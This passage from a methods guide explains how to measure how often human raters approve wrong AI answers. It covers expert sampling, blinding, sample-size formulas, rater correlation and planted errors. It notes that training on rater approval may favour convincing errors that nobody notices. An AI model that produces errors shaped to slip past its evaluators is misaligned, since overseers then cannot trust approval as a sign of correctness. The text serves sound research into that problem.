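5. Compare the false positive rates again on questions that both models got wrong, separately for each type of error.
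6. Give a random share of the raters more time, access to sources, or both.

The sample sent to experts must be random. If experts check only the outputs that raters rejected or disagreed about, they will never see an error that every rater approved. When experts are scarce, researchers can instead sample approved and rejected outputs separately and weight the results.

Suppose raters approve 7,000 of 10,000 outputs. Experts check 200 of the approved outputs and find 30 wrong, then check 200 of the rejected ones and find 140 wrong. These 400 checks imply that about 1,050 of the approved outputs and 2,100 of the rejected ones are wrong. The estimated false positive rate is then 1,050 out of 3,150, or 33%, and estimated correctness is 68.5%.

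In the made-up case A, the false positive rate rose only because training had removed most of the obvious errors and left the convincing ones. Comparing errors of the same type guards against this effect and would have shown no change. The researchers should sort errors by what is wrong with them, such as an invented quotation or a missed case in a program, before they see the raters' verdicts, so that they don't class an error as convincing just because the raters missed it.

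Blinding may fail if one model has a recognisable style. The researchers can ask raters at the end to guess which answers came from the trained model, and report how often the guesses were right.

The extra time and sources in step 6 help explain why raters miss errors. If raters with half an hour catch many errors that raters with three minutes approve, the problem is mostly haste. If only the raters with sources improve, the others lacked evidence. If neither change helps, the raters probably lack the knowledge to recognise the errors, and the next comparison should be with experts.

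A study should also ask raters what they think is wrong with each answer they reject. Raters can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, as one programmer did in the study by Wen and colleagues. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies rarely check whether judges have found the real fault. They have published correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors. Researchers can use these notes to count how many raters rejected a flawed solution for the right reason.

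### How many wrong answers does a study need?

Suppose the false positive rate is 40% before training and 50% afterwards. A study should have a good chance of noticing this rise, usually 80% (its power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of wrong outputs it needs from each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

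where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 = 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 wrong outputs per model is a reasonable target. The replication that could settle the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment needs about the same number.

A study with 100 wrong outputs per model would detect this rise about 30% of the time. A study would need about 1,530 wrong outputs per model to detect a rise from 40% to 45%.

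Researchers must score many more outputs than the number of errors they need, because most of a good model's answers are right. If the trained model is wrong on 20% of questions, they must score 1,950 answers to find 390 wrong ones. If the earlier model was wrong on 40%, the share of questions both models get wrong would be between 8%, if their errors are unrelated, and 20%, if the trained model fails only where the earlier one did. Finding 390 shared failures would then take between 1,950 and about 4,900 questions. Researchers can score these quickly with an answer key, but experts who spend an hour on each answer would need about 2,000 hours per model even for 1,950 questions.

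The formula also treats every verdict as independent. In practice, some raters are more lenient than others, so two verdicts from the same rater tell the researchers less than verdicts from two different people. If each rater judges m wrong outputs and different raters judge each model, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between one rater's verdicts on different wrong outputs. With 20 outputs per rater and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The study then needs about 760 wrong outputs per model and 38 raters to judge them.

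Collecting verdicts on more outputs can't make up for having too few raters. At the same ρ, ten raters provide no more information than 200 independent verdicts, however many outputs they judge.

Having every rater judge both models, as Wen and colleagues did, is more efficient. A lenient rater then raises both models' false positive rates, so the effect largely cancels out of the difference between them. Raters still vary in how strongly the trained model's errors affect them, and a study with few raters can't measure that variation well.

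The analysis should account for this kind of dependence. A mixed-effects model, for example, estimates the difference between the two models while giving each rater and each question its own baseline. Jain and colleagues used such a model with a separate baseline for each conversation. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had discussed a debate in the same room into a cluster, because they had influenced each other. Michael and colleagues treated their sessions as independent, though some concerned the same story, and acknowledge that this isn't strictly true.

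### When no stronger standard exists

Some tasks, such as setting a company's strategy or choosing a research topic, may have no answer key and no consensus among experts. In such cases, the developer can report the approval rate, describe the raters, and state that correctness is unknown. The developer can still learn something about the errors the raters missed.

A study can have approved outputs reviewed again by people with more time, more sources or a model's critique. These reviewers should confirm each reported problem themselves, so that imaginary ones aren't counted. The share of approved outputs with a confirmed problem is a minimum for the true share, because the reviewers can miss errors too.

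If two reviewers check the same outputs separately, a study can roughly estimate the total number of errors with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 errors on both lists. The second reviewer has caught half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer catches half of all errors, there are 60 in total, 10 of which neither reviewer found. The estimate includes errors the reviewers missed by chance, but not errors that neither could recognise. If the outputs contained another 60 of those, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60.

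Researchers can plant errors so that they don't have to judge the original answer. Someone adds a known mistake to a sound answer, and the researchers count how many raters notice it. Raters must also see unaltered answers, or a rater who rejected everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI reports that in the CriticGPT project, the person who had inserted a bug also compared the critiques and could easily tell which ones had caught it.

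Planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder to spot and, on average, more serious than the natural ones. This was partly deliberate, because they had asked contractors to check that an AI critic sometimes missed the planted bug. Raters had already caught all of the natural bugs. Neither set represents the errors that a model makes and nobody notices, which training on approval may favour. Raters who catch 90% of planted errors may therefore catch far fewer of the model's own.

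Planted errors are better suited to testing the effect of style. Researchers could insert the same false statement, such as a wrong drug dose, into answers written before and after training, and randomly assign raters to the answers. If raters miss the statement more often in the trained model's answers, something about how those answers are written makes errors harder to notice. The test can't measure how often the trained model itself would give a wrong dose.
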